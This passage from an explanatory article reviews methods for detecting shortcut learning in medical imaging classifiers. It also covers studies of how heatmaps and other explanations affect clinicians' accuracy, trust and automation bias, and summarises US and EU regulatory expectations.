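| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the lesion | Whether the model can reach the same answer without it | A shortcut that matters only when the lesion is visible |
| Hide the background | Whether performance depends on anything outside the organ | Shortcuts inside the organ, such as contrast |
| Score subgroups separately | Whether errors depend on a known feature, such as a drain | Features that nobody recorded |
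| Test at other hospitals | Whether performance depends on local features | Shortcuts that exist at both hospitals |
| Change one feature in an image | Whether that feature affects the prediction | Features that nobody thought to change |

If a classifier still recognises a disease after researchers hide the diseased area, it must be using other evidence. Wallis and Buvat showed that this can happen with brain tumours. The mask itself can reveal the answer, because a large hole suggests a large tumour, so healthy images need holes of the same sizes. Viviano and colleagues shuffled the hidden pixels differently each time to avoid adding a consistent artefact.

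Hiding the background is easier when software can outline the organ. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the datasets. Isolating the lungs removes a marker in the corner of the image but leaves the scanner's typical contrast in the lungs themselves.

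Unlike the overall score, subgroup scores can reveal a shortcut that the test images share with the training images, as the comparison of pneumothorax cases with and without drains showed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance also fell on two collections of chest radiographs when the researchers left out images with drains. The main difficulties are finding out which images contain the feature and collecting enough cases without it. The score for a small subgroup is uncertain, and its patients may differ in other ways, such as in disease severity.

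Testing a model at other hospitals has a great advantage over the other checks, because nobody has to guess the shortcut first. But a fall in performance doesn't identify the cause, since the labels or the patients may also be different. Good performance doesn't prove that the model relies on the right evidence either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is correlated with the disease at both the original and the new hospital, the shortcut still works. Chest drains are an obvious example of a shortcut that can work at both, because doctors use them everywhere.

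**Counterfactual images** show what a radiograph would look like with one thing changed. For example, an auditor could remove only the drain from a radiograph of a collapsed lung. If the predicted probability of a collapsed lung fell from 90% to 30%, and the edit changed nothing else, the drain must have affected the prediction for that patient.

Image generators make such edits easier but less controlled. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, the side markers and the borders of the image, and the classifiers reliably changed their predictions. This identified possible causes but couldn't show which change was responsible, so the team then swapped individual features. *RoentMod* notes that an earlier editing method invented details and that no radiologists had evaluated its images. Random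 patches of the same size, as in the marker experiment, are a useful control for any edit.

Researchers have also begun to look inside the network for shortcuts they haven't named. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of a pneumothorax classifier whose training data had a drain in every positive case, so there were no untreated cases to compare. The researchers split the network's internal values into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each image patch with only a few active features. An AI system then looks at the patches where each feature is strongest and rates the feature from 0 (evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly a shortcut). A high rating shows that the network can represent a drain. Testing whether its prediction depends on the drain requires switching the feature off and checking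 whether the classifier's score changes.

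## What do heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions?

Adding a heatmap to a model's advice usually changes clinicians' accuracy by only a few percentage points, and it has not reliably helped them notice when the model is wrong. A clinician has one map for one patient and often less than a minute to look at it, whereas an auditor can compare hundreds of maps and run further tests.

Experiments on heatmaps measure clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, their trust in the model, or their ability to spot its mistakes. A heatmap can raise trust without improving accuracy. It can also improve average accuracy while clinicians make more errors on the cases the model gets wrong.

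### How much a map adds to the advice

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. Of the 34 that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. This count overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared AI plus an explanation with no AI.

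In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The heatmaps were unusually good, with an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same image twice, since the plain scan always came first. Having the radiologists read some plain scans twice would have measured this effect.

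Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested heatmaps during live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians were given a highly accurate model with Grad-CAM maps, but did not change their diagnoses.

Results for explanations in general are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

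### Following wrong advice

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even without a heatmap, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

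Marks on the image can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

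### A deliberately biased model

A heatmap could protect clinicians if it showed that the model was using the wrong evidence. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a randomised study from 2023 tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. About half saw a heatmap alongside the AI's ratings.

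Each clinician saw ratings from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones. For instance, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps came from real models, and the biased model's maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

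| Model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have given some protection, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the harm.

This was also a favourable test, because a map that highlights bone is a fairly obvious warning to clinicians who are diagnosing pneumonia. A model's reliance on a chest drain or the contrast of the whole image would be harder to recognise. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

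### Good maps with bad advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, examined what happens when the quality of an explanation doesn't match the quality of the advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading chest radiographs, though most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 cases, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. The heatmaps were real and came from a coarse 7 by 7 grid.

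Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was. The team then sorted the cases into four groups:

| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

A heatmap can be misleading if it correctly highlights an abnormal part of the lung but the AI misidentifies the abnormality.

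Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But in the misleading and confusing cases, it was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps, and Kayser and colleagues conclude that people would have been better off without an explanation in those cases. In the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy with the heatmap and text together was 6.3 points higher than with the suggestion alone and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. The heatmap alone therefore added only about 1.8 points, even when its quality matched that of the advice.

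These results complicate the case for improving localisation, because a method that always highlights the lesion will produce maps that are more convincing when the diagnosis is right but also more misleading when it is wrong. Maps would help clinicians catch errors only if they looked worse when the model was wrong, but Chapagai and colleagues found that wrong predictions on chest radiographs usually had plausible maps.

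Written explanations were riskier than heatmaps. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with heatmaps alone.

### Heatmaps from a weak model

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. Forty radiographers and 54 radiography students each received three examinations and judged whether an abnormality was present, first without AI, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

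| Examinations | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap made no difference on average when the AI was right. For examinations with an abnormality, it significantly lowered accuracy. Students said they changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, and qualified radiographers after 14.3%.

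The improvement after the diagnosis is hard to interpret. Participants judged single images in the earlier steps but the whole examination in the last one, so seeing all the images together may have helped. Their accuracy without AI was also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many took part on a mobile phone, which is a poor substitute for a diagnostic screen.

### Boxes instead of heatmaps

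One of the clearest benefits comes from an experiment that used no heatmaps. In 2022, 132 radiologists and 88 emergency or internal medicine physicians in the United States each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Some participants saw a local explanation, which drew boxes around the regions said to support the advice. The others saw a global explanation, which was a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis.

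| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant only when the advice was right. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without checking it, which saves time when the AI is right and is dangerous when it is wrong. Nobody in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped, the example images may have hurt, or both.

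Three radiologists created these explanations, and they drew tighter boxes when the simulated AI reported high confidence. A heatmap from a real classifier may cover half a lung or peak in the wrong place, so it can't direct attention as precisely. The 7.5-point advantage therefore probably overstates what heatmaps can do. Blurred maps may also inspire less unwarranted trust than clean boxes, but none of these experiments compared the two on the same cases.

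### Trust is not a measure of safety

Researchers have studied trust much more often than safety. In Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 studies, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The evidence is also limited because 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer.

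*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024) similarly reports that explanations were linked to higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. In one of them, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust, though greater trust is good only if the model is reliable.

Lower trust can be the right response, but it may not prevent errors. Among Rainey and colleagues' participants, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 for students and from 3.9 to 3.2 for radiographers. The drop was reasonable because the model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, but participants still became slightly less accurate on those nine.

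Preferences are an even poorer guide. Kayser and colleagues' participants liked written explanations best, although these led to the most over-reliance. They liked heatmaps least, slightly less than no explanation. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier made the predictions.

### Why surgeons disliked saliency maps

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate, on a satisfaction questionnaire, five ways to explain an AI that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery.

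| Explanation | What it shows | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How certain the AI is at each place | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage per structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene matches the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Regions most important to the AI | 3.62 |

The saliency map scored lowest, and the surgeons ranked it second to last of the five explanations. They did not rank it significantly higher than the plain outlines with no explanation. One surgeon complained that the map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that it emphasised the most obvious boundaries instead of the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

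The team drew the maps as illustrations on a single still image, so blur or poor localisation in a real heatmap can't explain the low scores. The surgeons objected to the kind of information a saliency map gives. The study measured only opinions, so the surgeons' performance might differ from what their ratings suggest.

### Should software show the map?

The best argument for showing a heatmap is that it shows the clinician where to check. If it highlights a small nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist can look again and judge the nodule directly. For that purpose, the map doesn't have to explain the model faithfully. It also adds little time. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 39.6 seconds per case with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

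A map can also expose an absurd prediction, as in the "revealing" cases. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used one type of explanation to check individual lesions and find local errors, but it did not let them evaluate the logic behind the cancer stage the AI assigned.

The argument against showing heatmaps is that one that highlights a plausible area makes a wrong answer more credible. Looking at the area again may not correct the error, because the clinician will often find something there that could fit the suggested diagnosis. The risk is probably greatest for inexperienced readers, who were the most easily misled in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments and also most need help.

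The evidence better supports using a heatmap as a prompt to look again than as a way to decide whether to believe the model. Software could encourage this by having clinicians enter their own judgement before it shows the AI's. Khan and colleagues suggest a switch that turns the AI overlay on and off. They also cite simulation studies in which certainty estimates seemed to help surgeons trust the AI to the right degree.

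### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Neither US nor EU rules require a heatmap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much imaging AI as medical device software. US law exempts some clinical decision support from these rules, but according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however good its explanations are.

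In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators encourage developers to tell users how a model performs in different groups of patients and what data they trained it on. In further non-binding principles from June 2024, they ask developers to communicate the intended use and limitations, and information about the algorithm where appropriate.

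The European Union's AI Act classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's performance, limitations and human oversight. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but this right doesn't apply to medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

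Khan and colleagues cite DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, as a reason to study how explanations affect clinicians. There is still no generally accepted measure of an explanation's quality, so a hospital has no standard score for comparing two products with heatmaps.
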